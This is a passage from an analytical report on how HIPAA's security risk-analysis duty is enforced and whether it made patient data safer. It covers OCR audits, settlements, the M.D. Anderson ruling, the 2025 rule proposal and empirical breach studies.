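HHS had previously applied the $1.5m cap to every tier. IAPP's *Why this case doesn't mean game over for HIPAA data security enforcement*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, says the statute is convoluted and can support either reading. It calls $100,000 a trifling cap for a violation that might expose millions of records. Under that annual cap, a hospital that lacked an adequate risk analysis for three years, but not through wilful neglect, would owe at most $300,000 for that failure. OCR could add penalties for any other provisions the hospital broke.

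None of the penalty tiers requires harm, but harm is one of the factors OCR considers when it sets the amount. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, writing on the TeachPrivacy blog, thinks the regulations give harm too much weight. HIPAA penalties do not compensate patients, and the harm from a particular violation may be a matter of chance. Solove would base the penalty on the harm a violation was likely to cause and on the amount needed to deter such violations.

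Few cases end in a payment. According to IAPP, between 2003 and early 2021 OCR received more than 254,940 complaints and opened more than 1,067 compliance reviews, but obtained a settlement payment or penalty in only 95 cases. Many of the complaints fall outside HIPAA or have nothing to do with security, so the ratio makes OCR look more lenient towards poor security than it was. Still, 95 payments in almost 18 years is about five a year for the US health care industry.

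### What the auditors found

Audits can reveal a poor risk analysis before a breach does. Congress required HHS to conduct them periodically. After a pilot with 115 covered entities, HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) audited another 166 covered entities and 41 business associates, and published the results in its *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020). OCR chose the organisations at random from pools designed to include different types and sizes. It checked risk analysis and risk management at 63 of the covered entities and all the business associates. Each organisation had ten business days to send its documents, which OCR rated from 1 (in compliance) to 5 (no evidence of a serious attempt).

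| Rating | Risk analysis: covered entities | Risk analysis: business associates | Risk management: covered entities | Risk management: business associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2: met or substantially met the duty | 14% | 17% | 6% | 12% |
| 3: minimal, inadequate effort | 32% | 39% | 24% | 20% |
| 4: negligible effort | 33% | 29% | 44% | 51% |
| 5: no serious attempt shown | 21% | 15% | 25% | 17% |

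More than ten years after the risk-analysis duty took effect, only nine of the 63 covered entities in the sample (14%) had substantially met it. The sample is small, so chance could have skewed this result, but the true share was probably no higher than about 25%.

Many of these organisations did not have the files one would expect if process duties mostly produced paperwork and left practices unchanged. Some sent OCR irrelevant documents, including a description of a patient's prescription coverage and a sign-off page for a code of conduct. Others sent policy manuals from an outside supplier with no sign that anyone had adapted them or put them into practice, a good example of symbolic compliance. Many had paid outside companies to do their risk analyses, and those analyses often fell short too.

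Even fewer organisations met the duty to manage their risks. Some had identified risks and not acted on them, and in several cases they had planned encryption but had not carried it out or had taken too long. There were also signs of improvement, such as one small provider whose risk analysis was inadequate in 2010, much better in 2013 and detailed by 2015.

These were desk audits, in which OCR reviewed documents and did not inspect computers, so the ratings depended on an organisation's records, which could be better or worse than its security. Some failures may reflect confusion about the audit itself. Of the 56 organisations that responded to OCR's draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood either the law or the request for documents. More than half of the health care providers in the full audit were practitioners, so the results may not represent large hospitals well.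 The audits are strong evidence that organisations were not documenting their risk analyses properly, but weaker evidence about how secure their systems were.

OCR's next steps probably did more damage to the duty's credibility. The HHS Office of Inspector General's report *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) found that OCR had identified serious compliance problems at more than 70 of the audited organisations but opened follow-up reviews of only three, just one of which concerned the Security Rule. OCR did not require the organisations to correct the problems or check whether they had. It had tested at most eight of the 180 items in its audit protocol, none of them a physical or technical safeguard, and it had conducted no audits since 2017. OCR blamed these gaps on a lack of money.

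OCR accepted three of the inspector general's four recommendations but rejected the fourth, which was to make sure that audited organisations fix their deficiencies promptly. It argued that an organisation can choose to pay a penalty instead of agreeing to a corrective plan, and that OCR has no power to compel the correction, though it had asked Congress for authority to seek court orders. OCR also treated the audits as voluntary and feared that mandatory corrections would discourage organisations from taking part. The inspector general replied that paying a penalty does not excuse anyone from complying with the rule. That is legally correct, but because OCR can't obtain a court order and seldom returns to check, an organisation can in practice pay the penalty and remain non-compliant.

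The HHS Office of Inspector General closed all four recommendations in July 2026. It recorded three as implemented, including one to extend the audits to physical and technical safeguards. It closed the fourth, on correcting deficiencies, as unimplemented.

### The Risk Analysis Initiative

In October 2024 OCR began the Risk Analysis Initiative, a campaign of cases focused on the risk-analysis duty. On 18 June 2026 HHS announced the initiative's 14th action, a settlement with the health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware attack (HHS, 2026).

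A February 2026 settlement shows how such a case proceeds (HHS, 2026). An attacker used phishing messages to get into an employee's email account at Top of the World Ranch Treatment Center, an Illinois provider of substance use disorder treatment. The centre concluded that the attack had compromised the data of 1,980 patients, and it filed a breach report in March 2023. OCR investigated in response and found evidence that the centre had never done an accurate and thorough risk analysis. Almost three years after the report, the centre paid $103,000 and agreed to two years of monitoring.

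Under its corrective action plan, the centre must complete a risk analysis, write and carry out a plan to reduce the risks it finds, revise its policies and train its staff every year. The Security Rule already required most of this, so the new burdens are the payment and OCR's supervision. OCR did not have to prove that a risk analysis would have stopped the attack. An analysis might have done so, for example by leading the centre to require a second proof of identity at login, but an employee can fall for a phishing message even at an organisation with an excellent analysis.

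HHS announced four more settlements on 23 April 2026, totalling $1,165,000. All four followed ransomware attacks, and in each case OCR found that the organisation had not done an adequate risk analysis.

| Organisation | Breach reported | People affected | Settlement announced | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Imaging | May 2020 | 244,813 | April 2026 | $375,000 |
| Axia Women's Health | December 2020 | 37,989 | April 2026 | $320,000 |
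| Star Group health plan | October 2021 | 9,316 | April 2026 | $245,000 |
| Consociate Health | November 2021 | 136,539 | April 2026 | $225,000 |
| Top of the World Ranch | March 2023 | 1,980 | February 2026 | $103,000 |

The organisations settled between three and six years after they reported the breaches. By then a hospital may have replaced much of the technology that its missing analysis should have covered. The payments also had little to do with the number of victims. Top of the World Ranch paid about $52 per person affected, and Assured Imaging about $1.50. These amounts make more sense if OCR is penalising the same omission in each case, and adjusting for the organisation's circumstances, than if it is making organisations pay for harm.

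OCR's count of initiative cases understates its work on risk analysis. The count rose only from 11 in February to 13 in late April, although all four April settlements involved the duty to analyse risks. OCR has also said that it is extending the initiative to risk management. This matters because an organisation that finds a risk and ignores it could escape a campaign that penalises only the failure to look for risks. The audits suggest that such organisations are common.

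### A process duty with an outcome trigger

Each of the five organisations in the table came to OCR's attention by reporting a breach, and IAPP found that breach notices prompted most of OCR's compliance reviews up to 2021. OCR sometimes acts on a complaint and can act on an audit, but an organisation with no risk analysis has been unlikely to face enforcement if it had no breach.

The Security Rule therefore makes organisations legally liable for failing to follow a process, but in practice their chance of paying depends heavily on whether they have a breach. This considerably weakens the incentive to do a risk analysis. OCR received reports of more than 600 large breaches in 2022, and Solove estimates that it obtains payment in about 10 to 12 cases a year, or roughly one for every 50 large breaches. If a clinic has a 5% chance of a large breach each year, and then a one-in-50 chance of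 paying $250,000, its expected payment is $250 a year (5% × 2% × $250,000). The 5% is an assumption, but even at 20% the expected payment would be $1,000 a year, which is less than a thorough analysis would probably cost.

A breach brings other costs, such as notifying patients, restoring systems and perhaps defending lawsuits. These give the clinic a reason to improve its security whether or not it documents the analysis, and for many organisations they probably matter more than OCR does.

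OCR has reasonable grounds for starting with breaches. It cannot inspect every doctor's office in the country, breach reports take almost no effort to obtain, and organisations with poor security presumably have more breaches. But this method also makes enforcement depend partly on luck. If two clinics have equally poor risk analyses and a thief steals a laptop from only one of them, OCR is more likely to investigate that one.

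### M.D. Anderson and the meaning of "a mechanism"

OCR's best-known defeat was over encryption. In 2012 and 2013, the University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center lost patient data in three incidents. A thief stole an unencrypted laptop with the records of more than 29,000 people, and a trainee and a visiting researcher each lost an unencrypted USB drive. OCR imposed a penalty of $4,348,000. The hospital appealed, and on 14 January 2021 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit threw out the penalty as "arbitrary, capricious, and otherwise unlawful", as Covington's *M.D. Anderson Wins Appeal Over $4.3 Million HIPAA Penalty* (2021) reports.

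The rule directs organisations to "implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt" electronic health information. The court reasoned that M.D. Anderson had done so, because it had given employees an encryption tool and instructions for using it. Some employees had not used the tool, but in the court's view this did not prove that the hospital lacked a mechanism. The court also read the rule as neither specifying how effective the mechanism had to be nor requiring the hospital to encrypt every device.

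Justia's case summary, *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), lists three other grounds for the decision. The court held that losing data to a thief is not a "disclosure", which it read as requiring an affirmative act. It faulted HHS for penalising this hospital but not others that had done much the same. It also found the penalties too high under the statute. HHS had by then conceded that it could not defend a penalty of more than $450,000.

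The encryption ruling has drawn three criticisms. IAPP argues that the court ignored the word "implement". The administrative judge who first heard the case had found "half-hearted and incomplete efforts" at encryption, and the hospital began encrypting laptops on a large scale only after the theft. HHS had also accepted less than full encryption. It treated the violation as over in January 2013, when the hospital reported that it had encrypted 98% of its computers, which would have left about 668 unencrypted.

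In *The False Dilemmas of the Fifth Circuit's HIPAA Ruling*, Francis (2021) objects that the court set aside the "addressable" test in a footnote. Under that test, M.D. Anderson had to decide whether encryption was appropriate in its environment. It had decided that encryption was appropriate, and HHS penalised it for not following through. Solove accepts that a few unencrypted devices do not prove a violation. But he thinks the court should have asked whether the encryption mechanism was reasonably effective, because otherwise a hospital could satisfy the rule with encryption software that doesn't work.

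Solove's reading seems the most sensible because it gives effect to the word "implement" without making every lost laptop a violation. Under the court's reading, an organisation could comply merely by owning the software.

The ruling binds courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it doesn't necessarily weaken the risk-analysis duty. Unlike the encryption clause, the provisions on risk analysis and risk management set a standard of quality that OCR can enforce, because they require the analysis to be "accurate and thorough" and the measures to be "sufficient".

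The court's objection to unequal treatment could cause OCR more trouble. OCR obtains only 10 or 12 payments a year, against thousands of violations, so nearly any organisation that pays could say it was singled out. Solove doubts that any agency has the resources to penalise every violator. IAPP suggests that HHS should at least explain where it draws the line. Settlements rarely do this, because the organisation admits nothing and OCR never has to state exactly how the risk analysis fell short. Even after two decades of enforcement and many examples of failure, hospitals have few authoritative statements of what an adequate risk analysis requires.

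### Credit for recognised security practices

On 5 January 2021, nine days before the Fifth Circuit ruled, Congress amended the HITECH Act, the 2009 law that had raised HIPAA penalties, to require HHS to consider whether an organisation has had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. These include guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, and practices that HHS has developed with the health care industry. An organisation that can demonstrate them may receive a smaller fine, an early and favourable end to an audit, or lighter settlement terms. HHS cannot increase a fine because an organisation lacks them.

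This is a weak safe harbour. HHS must consider the practices, but it does not have to reduce anything, and an organisation that follows them must still comply with the Security Rule. In a 2022 request for comments, HHS took the position that an organisation had to use the practices actively and consistently, not just adopt them on paper. The 12-month condition also prevents a hospital from getting credit for a policy written just after an attack.

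The law rewards what an organisation did before the breach, so in principle it strengthens the incentive to prepare. But it can only reduce the penalty the organisation would otherwise expect to pay. The clinic expecting to pay $250 a year would save at most $250 a year, even with a complete exemption.

### The proposal to prescribe controls

In January 2025 HHS proposed to rewrite the Security Rule. *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) would keep the risk analysis but remove much of organisations' discretion over what to do afterwards. This would move the rule partway from what Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation towards prescribed controls.

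| Subject | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | "Required" or "addressable" | Nearly all required |
| Encryption | If reasonable and appropriate | Required, with limited exceptions |
| Multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | Not specified | Required, with limited exceptions |
| Risk analysis | "Accurate and thorough", in any format | Written, with specified contents, based on an inventory of equipment and a map of where data move |
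| Testing | Periodic evaluation | Vulnerability scans every six months, and a simulated attack and a compliance audit every year |
| Recovery | A plan to restore lost data | Written procedures to restore certain systems and data within 72 hours |

HHS said it made the proposal because health care had come to depend on networked computers, large breaches and ransomware attacks were increasing, and OCR kept finding the same deficiencies in its investigations. HHS also thought the many voluntary guidelines, including its own, had not been instructive enough, and it wanted to respond to court decisions affecting enforcement. The proposal would add definitions of "implement" and "deploy", which might prevent another court from treating the existence of a mechanism as sufficient.

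HHS argued that most organisations should already be using encryption. Most software now includes it, and affordable tools exist where it doesn't, so having each hospital analyse whether encryption is reasonable no longer achieves much. The case for requiring encryption outright is strong. OCR can check whether a laptop is encrypted far more easily than whether a risk analysis is accurate, and the audits found organisations that had identified the need for encryption but not acted on it.

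The proposal drew more than 4,000 comments, according to Chambers' *HHS Best Practices for ePHI Protection*. Hospital groups asked the Trump administration to withdraw it. They objected to the cost, which HHS put at about $9bn in the first year, and to a timetable they considered unrealistic, especially for small and rural hospitals with few technical staff. They also argued that the proposal conflicted with the 2021 law, in which Congress had chosen to encourage recognised practices through leniency.

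HHS had anticipated some of this, arguing that small and rural providers also need strong security to care for patients and that most existing obligations would not change substantially. It therefore proposed the standard compliance period of 180 days, starting when the rule takes effect, 60 days after publication. But the claim that most obligations would not change substantially is hard to reconcile with an estimated cost of $9bn. If hospitals had been doing what HHS believes the current rule requires, much of the work would already be finished. The estimate suggests either that the proposal would add a great deal or that many organisations never met the current rule, and the audits make the second explanation at least partly plausible.

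A list of controls also becomes outdated. HHS last revised the Security Rule in 2013, although the law allows it to modify a standard up to once a year. If HHS took as long to update the new list, hospitals in the late 2030s would be following technical requirements from 2025. Keeping the risk analysis requirement alongside the list would offer some protection, provided OCR enforced both.

HHS has put off a final rule until at least July 2027 and has confirmed that the current rule remains in force in the meantime. If HHS published the final rule that month and kept the proposed timetable, organisations would have until about March 2028 to comply.

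## Did HIPAA's risk-assessment duty make patient data safer?

HIPAA's risk-assessment duty probably made patient data a little safer, mostly at organisations whose security was poor to begin with, though the evidence even for this is thin. The number of large health care breaches has more than tripled since 2010, but it would probably have risen whatever the law required, so the trend doesn't show whether the duty helped. Several research teams have instead compared organisations with one another. Most of their studies measure the effect of security spending, technology or disclosure rules, and only two come close to testing the duty to analyse risks.

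### The rise in reported breaches

Since autumn 2009, OCR has published the reports it receives of breaches affecting 500 or more people. *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) sorted 6,468 of these reports by cause.

| Year reported | Large breaches | Hacking and other IT incidents | All other causes | Patient records affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
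| 2010 | 216 | 8 | 208 | 6.1m |
| 2013 | 276 | 29 | 247 | 7.0m |
| 2015 | 269 | 55 | 214 | 112.5m |
| 2018 | 369 | 165 | 204 | 15.2m |
| 2021 | 715 | 547 | 168 | 60.2m |
| 2023 | 745 | 602 | 143 | 166.5m |

The rise has slowed since 2021. The *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, from HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR), lists 742 large breaches reported in 2024. *Healthcare Data Breach Statistics* (2026), a running count by the trade publication HIPAA Journal, lists a record 772 in 2025. From January to April 2026, organisations reported 252, 9.5% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The drop may be a real improvement or only a delay in posting, because OCR has been slow to add breaches to its public list since the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025.

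The number of people affected each year depends heavily on a few enormous breaches. In February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a clearinghouse that processes insurance claims, with ransomware and stole the data of about 192.7 million people. That is almost four-fifths of the roughly 243 million people OCR counts as affected by large breaches that occurred in 2024. The insurer Anthem accounts for about 70% of the 2015 total, and a contractor called Conduent for about 45% of the 138.5 million people affected in 2025. A high annual total may therefore be a very poor measure of security at the several hundred other organisations that reported breaches, let alone at those that had none.

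### What else could have raised the count

These figures can't be used for a before-and-after comparison because most organisations had been subject to the Security Rule for more than four years when the official count began. The rule also covers the whole industry, so there is no comparison group of similar American hospitals without the duty.

The threat also changed. Hacking and other IT incidents rose from 8 in 2010 to 602 in 2023, while breaches from all other causes fell by about 30%. Theft fell especially sharply. *Business Associates' Involvement in US Health Care Data Breaches* (Ignatovski, 2026) attributes 135 of the 199 large breaches in its 2010 data to theft, but only 10 of the 535 in its 2024 data. The HIPAA Journal credits encryption, better tracking of devices and the move to cloud storage.

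This is the change we would hope to see if process duties improved safety, since a clinic that analyses its risks should notice its unencrypted laptops. But encryption also affects the statistics directly, because organisations don't have to report the loss of properly encrypted data. Thieves could steal as many laptops as before, but if the laptops were encrypted, the thefts wouldn't enter OCR's count. Patients are still better off, because the thieves can't read the files. It is much harder to say how much of the encryption resulted from HIPAA, since encryption also became cheaper and easier to use over the same period.

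Hospitals now have more electronic data to lose, and they connect more of it. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) found that hospitals with more digitised records had more publicised breaches, especially if their systems made it easy to combine all of a patient's records. Mergers add to the risk. *M&A Effect on Data Breaches in Hospitals* (Clement, 2023) studied hospital mergers between 2010 and 2022 and found that breaches more than doubled in the two years after a deal.

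Better detection can make security look worse when it has improved. Suppose hospitals have 1,000 breaches a year and discover one in ten, so they report 100. Better security then cuts the true number to 600, and better monitoring raises the discovery rate to one in five. The hospitals now report 120 breaches, 20% more than before, even though patients are safer.

HIPAA itself may contribute to this effect. The Security Rule requires organisations to review their system logs regularly, so a hospital that starts complying is more likely to notice an intruder. The HIPAA Journal suggests that the low number of hacking reports in the early years may partly reflect undetected attacks. It also notes that many hacking incidents reported between 2014 and 2018 had happened months or years earlier.

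### Extending the duty to vendors

A 2013 rule extended HIPAA liability to business associates, who had to comply by that September. This is the closest thing to an experiment on HIPAA liability. If the threat of liability improves security, business associates' breaches should have fallen relative to those of the organisations already covered.

Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Profiles in patient privacy protection*, tested this with 1,819 large breaches reported between October 2009 and January 2017. One of their methods, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group the new rule affected.

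| | Breaches per month before | Breaches per month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business associates | 3.57 | 2.84 | −0.73 |
| Comparison group | 13.27 | 22.57 | +9.30 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −10.03 |

By this calculation, the rule prevented about ten breaches a month. But 9.30 of the 10.03 comes from the increase in the comparison group, and the decline among business associates is small enough to be due to chance. The method assumes that without the rule both groups would have gained the same number of breaches, which is hard to believe because the comparison group started with almost four times as many. If business associates' breaches would instead have grown by 70%, as the comparison group's did, they would have had about 6.1 a month without the rule, and the apparent effect would be about three breaches a month.

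Yaraghi and Gopal also fitted a model that allows for each group's earlier trend. Business associates' breaches were roughly level before the rule and declined afterwards, while the gap between the two groups widened faster than before. They estimate from this model that the rule had prevented 165 breaches by January 2017. This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but the estimate still includes the effect of anything else that affected the two groups differently after 2013.

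Breach counts also depend on who reports the breach. When a business associate loses a hospital's data, it has to tell the hospital, which may then report the breach to HHS. Yaraghi and Gopal count 279 breaches among business associates. Ignatovski also includes breaches that involved a business associate but were reported by a hospital or insurer, and his annual figures add up to 395 by the end of 2016.

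On this broader definition, the effect disappears. Business associates were involved in 131 of the 617 large breaches in 2010–12 (21.2%) and 194 of the 912 in 2014–16 (21.3%), so their breaches grew at about the same rate as everyone else's. Their share then rose to 36.6% in 2020–25, as hospitals moved more data to outside suppliers and ransomware attacks multiplied.

A constant share could hide some improvement if business associates were holding more of the industry's data each year. The rule may well have had a modest effect, but 165 prevented breaches looks too high given Ignatovski's figures. Even a clear result would not show the effect of the risk-analysis duty alone, because business associates became liable for the rest of the Security Rule at the same time.

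### Paying hospitals to attest to a risk analysis

Federal subsidies provide a more direct test of the risk analysis. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, hospitals could claim payments for the "meaningful use" of electronic health records. To qualify, a hospital had to attest that it had met a list of objectives, including conducting or reviewing the risk analysis that HIPAA already required and correcting the deficiencies it found.

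Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied hospitals that attested to the first stage of the programme. They matched each with hospitals that had looked about equally likely to attest, and then compared how breaches changed in the two groups. The results depended on the type of breach:

- External breaches fell in the short term, but hospitals saw no further improvement the next year.
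- Accidental internal breaches, such as an employee sending a file to the wrong person, rose at first and fell later.
- Malicious internal breaches showed no link with attestation.

A risk analysis could plausibly produce the first result. A hospital that looks for weaknesses for the first time should find some easy ones, such as an old server that nobody has updated, and fixing them would cause a one-time drop in external breaches. Later analyses might find less, or the hospital might put less effort into them after receiving the money.

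The temporary rise in accidental breaches has at least two possible explanations. Employees may have made more mistakes while learning a new records system, or the hospital may have begun to notice mistakes it had previously missed, in which case the increase would be a sign of better security.

Attestation covered much more than the risk analysis. Hospitals were also installing or expanding electronic records, which could themselves raise or lower the risk of a breach. Kim and Kwon (2019) therefore examine the combined effect of the records and the programme in *How Do EHRs and a Meaningful Use Initiative Affect Breaches of Patient Information?* Matching can account only for characteristics that researchers can observe. If better-managed hospitals attested sooner, their management might explain some of the fall in external breaches. OCR's later audits also give reason to suspect that some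 hospitals attested to risk analyses that OCR would have rejected.

The result is also hard to apply to liability because both groups of hospitals already owed the duty under HIPAA. The study therefore measures what happened when the government added money and a signed statement to an existing duty. If those additions led hospitals to do risk analyses they had been neglecting, the study offers mild support for risk analysis, but it also suggests that the threat of penalties had not been enough to make hospitals do it.

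### Compliance and investment

An average effect could hide large differences between hospitals. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) used data from 243 hospitals to examine how compliance and security affect each other. A hospital might become more secure by complying, or might reassess its compliance after a breach. Kwon and Johnson therefore estimated both relationships together, with separate estimates for hospitals with more and less mature security operations.

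| | Did compliance improve security? | Did breaches affect compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally mature hospitals | No | Yes, breaches reduced it |
| Operationally immature hospitals | Yes, significantly | No |

This makes sense if the rule works as a minimum standard. A hospital with a capable security team has probably already found the risks that a HIPAA risk analysis would reveal, so complying mainly adds documents. A hospital without such a team may never have made a list of its computers. The difference matters for policy because OCR's audits suggest that a great many organisations are like the second hospital.

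The evidence is weaker than the result suggests. The study measured perceived compliance, or how compliant hospitals believed they were, and a hospital that has just had a breach may become more pessimistic without having changed anything. Perceived compliance also covers HIPAA requirements other than risk assessment. With only 243 hospitals divided into two groups, a few unusual ones could affect the results.

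A year later, the same researchers studied the timing of security investments. Kwon and Johnson (2014), *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, compared controls that organisations adopted before any breach with those they adopted in response to one. They used a hazard model, which estimates the rate at which organisations that have not yet had a breach go on to have one. Proactive investments were associated with a lower rate, but reactive investments were not.

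They also found that legal pressure weakened the benefit of proactive investment, and concluded that voluntary investments improve security more than mandated ones. In one version of their model, which measures the controls by their monetary value and has 3,982 observations, each unit of proactive investment multiplied the breach rate by 0.960 without legal pressure, a reduction of 4%. With legal pressure, the multiplier was 0.960 × 1.032, or about 0.99, a reduction of only about 1%.

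In the same model, however, organisations with no security investment had an estimated breach rate about 79% lower if they were under legal pressure than if they were not, so this finding does not show that mandates fail. Legal pressure was associated with fewer breaches among organisations that invested least, and with less benefit from each additional purchase. That is compatible with the 2013 result, in which compliance helped the less mature hospitals.

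Neither finding establishes causation. Organisations that invest before anything goes wrong may also train their employees better and hire better managers. Kwon and Johnson correct statistically for this kind of self-selection, but such corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The risk-analysis duty also applied to every organisation under HIPAA, so the legal pressure in the model must have come from another source.

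### Did symbolic compliance cause breaches?

The paperwork hypothesis predicts that two hospitals with the same security tools can get different results because only one of them uses the tools. Angst, Block and colleagues tested a version of this prediction in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), with more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. They counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, including firewalls, encryption and intrusion detection.

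Across all hospitals, those with more of the technologies had more breaches. The researchers checked whether breaches were causing hospitals to buy security by comparing investments in one year with breaches in others, and the result hardly changed. They suggest that hackers may see heavy investment as a challenge or a sign of valuable data. Another possible explanation is that these hospitals detected more of their breaches, since intrusion detection systems are designed to find breaches that a hospital would otherwise miss. Angst and colleagues cite an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten.

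Angst and colleagues then used a growth mixture model to group hospitals by how their chance of a breach changed over time. The chance rose steeply in one group, which they call symbolic adopters, and levelled off after 2006 in the other, which they call substantive adopters. More security technology was associated with a rising chance of a breach over the years among symbolic adopters, but the corresponding trend among substantive adopters was too weak to distinguish from zero. By 2013, the estimated yearly chance of a breach was 38 percentage points higher for symbolic adopters than for substantive adopters.

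The finding that symbolic adopters had more breaches is weaker evidence against paper compliance than it looks, because it is partly built into the method. The researchers didn't observe whether anyone followed the security policies or had set up the software properly. Their model assigned hospitals to the groups according to their breach histories. Similarly, if drivers were classed as careless based on their accident records, the careless group would tend to have more accidents.

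The researchers have some independent support for the labels. Based on institutional theory, which studies how organisations seek legitimacy, they expected symbolic adoption at hospitals that were older, smaller, for-profit, religiously affiliated or part of small health systems. Such hospitals were more likely to be in the high-breach group. Contrary to the prediction, teaching hospitals were less likely to be in it. But many of these characteristics might equally identify hospitals with old computers and small budgets, which could have more breaches even if they took their security policies seriously.

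The high-breach group must also have been small. Only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals, about 2%, had a recorded breach in 2013. If hospitals in this "symbolic" group really had at least a 38% chance of a breach, they made up at most about one hospital in 20. The study may have identified a few hospitals with serious, recurring problems. It does not show that most hospitals complied substantively, because a hospital with a worthless risk analysis and good luck would have ended up in the low-breach group.

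Even the number of breaches depends on how researchers choose to count them. When a health system had a breach, Angst and colleagues recorded one at each of its member hospitals, reasoning that hospitals in most systems share a patient index. They counted 515 breached hospitals for 2005–2010, while Kwon and Johnson had counted 234 using the same databases. Angst and colleagues' yearly total rose from 9 in 2005 to 202 in 2006, then fell to 37 in 2007, possibly because of one or two breaches at very large systems.

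### Encryption and the notification exemption

Researchers have examined encryption more directly than any other safeguard. Miller and Tucker compared hospitals' use of encryption software with their publicised data losses from 2005 to 2008. Hospitals that used the software were no less likely to lose data, and they had more losses through internal fraud and missing equipment.

One possible reason is that employees take less care when they think encryption protects the data. In 2006 a thief stole a laptop from the car of a nurse who worked for Troy Beaumont Hospital in Detroit. The laptop held the encrypted records of 28,400 patients, but the nurse had kept the username and password with it.

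Hospitals with more attractive data may also be more likely both to buy encryption and to lose data. To account for this, Miller and Tucker used a difference between state laws. Many states required organisations to notify people after a breach, but some made an exception if the lost data were encrypted. The exception gives hospitals a reason to buy encryption software but should not otherwise change how often they lose laptops. Using this difference, Miller and Tucker again found that encryption was associated with more data losses. As a check, they looked at states whose notification laws had the exception but did not cover hospitals, and found that hospitals there were no more likely to adopt encryption.

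The exemption therefore seems to have changed what hospitals bought without reducing how often they lost data. That is discouraging for a safe harbour, but it may not mean that patients were worse off, because a stolen laptop counts as a loss in this study even if the thief cannot read anything on it.

The data are also rough. Volunteers collected the breach reports from news stories and public records requests, so the study covers only losses they learned of. The hospital survey asked whether hospitals used encryption but not how widely. M.D. Anderson, which provided encryption tools and still lost unencrypted devices, would presumably have counted as a user. The result is a good reason not to treat buying software as proof of security. It is weaker evidence about encryption that covers every device by default, which was much less common in 2008 than it is now.

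### Do penalties change what organisations do?

No published study seems to have examined whether an OCR penalty made the organisation that paid it more secure, or led its competitors to improve their security. This is a large gap, because deterrence is one of the main reasons for having penalties. OCR says its settlement announcements remind other organisations of their duties, which is plausible, but a reminder does not necessarily change behaviour.

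The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) has good information about what organisations do after a breach. Its annual report lists the steps they most commonly reported taking after large breaches in 2024, including adding multi-factor authentication for remote access, retraining employees, encrypting data and performing a new risk analysis. OCR also found that many organisations had added multi-factor authentication only after a breach, although the danger of stolen passwords was already well known.

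So organisations do change their practices, but only after a breach. OCR's enforcement can't explain all of these changes, since a hospital hit by ransomware has many reasons of its own to improve. Payments are also too rare to explain most of them. OCR resolved 785 breach investigations in 2024, and only 12, or 1.5%, ended in a settlement payment or penalty. Those 12 organisations paid $7.8m, an average of about $650,000 each. The HIPAA Journal counted a backlog of 936 large breaches that OCR was still investigating or had not begun to investigate in 2026, up from 882 in 2024.

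After a breach, hospitals spend more on advertising, which does nothing for security. *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (2019) compared 72 breached hospitals with a control group of 915. Annual advertising spending was 64% higher after a breach than it would otherwise have been, though this estimate is very imprecise (the plausible range is 7% to 252%). The hospitals may have been trying to repair their reputations and keep their patients. This suggests that they expect a breach to lose them business, and that they put some of their effort into limiting the damage to themselves.

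Measuring the effect of penalties by counting breaches would be hard because breaches are rare. In the data that Angst and colleagues used, about 2% of hospitals had one in an average year. Ten years of enforcement at the 2024 rate would produce 120 penalised organisations, and if 2% of them had a breach each year, that would be only two or three breaches a year in total. Even if penalties halved that number, chance could easily hide the effect. Comparing security practices would be more informative. Researchers could check whether organisations that paid adopted multi-factor authentication sooner than similar ones whose cases OCR closed with advice. They could also check whether neighbouring hospitals adopted it faster after OCR announced a settlement than before.

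### How closely the studies test the duty

Most of this research concerns possible effects of a risk analysis, or events that happened at the same time. The table ranks the main studies by how directly they bear on a legal duty to analyse risks.

| Study | What differed between the organisations or periods | How close it comes to the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Yaraghi and Gopal | Direct liability under HIPAA | Close, but includes all the other Security Rule duties |
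| Kwon and Johnson, 2018 | Attestation in return for federal payments | Close to the analysis itself, but both groups already owed the duty |
| Kwon and Johnson, 2013 | Perceived compliance | Moderate; covers compliance in general |
| Kwon and Johnson, 2014 | Timing of investment, and legal pressure | Indirect |
| Angst and colleagues | Number of security technologies, and breach history | Indirect |
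| Miller and Tucker | Encryption software, and exemptions from notification | Indirect; mainly about a technology and a disclosure rule |

The two closest studies both found some improvement. In one, the improvement mostly disappears under a broader definition of a business associate's breach. In the other, external breaches fell early, but the reduction did not continue to grow. The 2013 study plausibly suggests that improvement is most likely at hospitals with immature security. None of the six studies directly measured the quality of an organisation's risk analysis and then tracked its breaches, which would be the most useful comparison.

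Requiring a risk analysis also has a different effect from doing one, because many organisations don't comply. Only 14% of the covered entities OCR audited had substantially met the duty. Suppose a good risk analysis prevents 30% of an organisation's breaches, and that those 14% did one only because of the law. The law would then have reduced breaches across the industry by about 4%, or roughly 30 a year out of 700. Nobody could detect a change that small in the national figures, because they vary more than that from year to year. By OCR's count, large breaches rose by 17% in 2023 and fell by 9% in 2024, while the duty stayed the same.

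## How did the FTC decide what counts as reasonable security?

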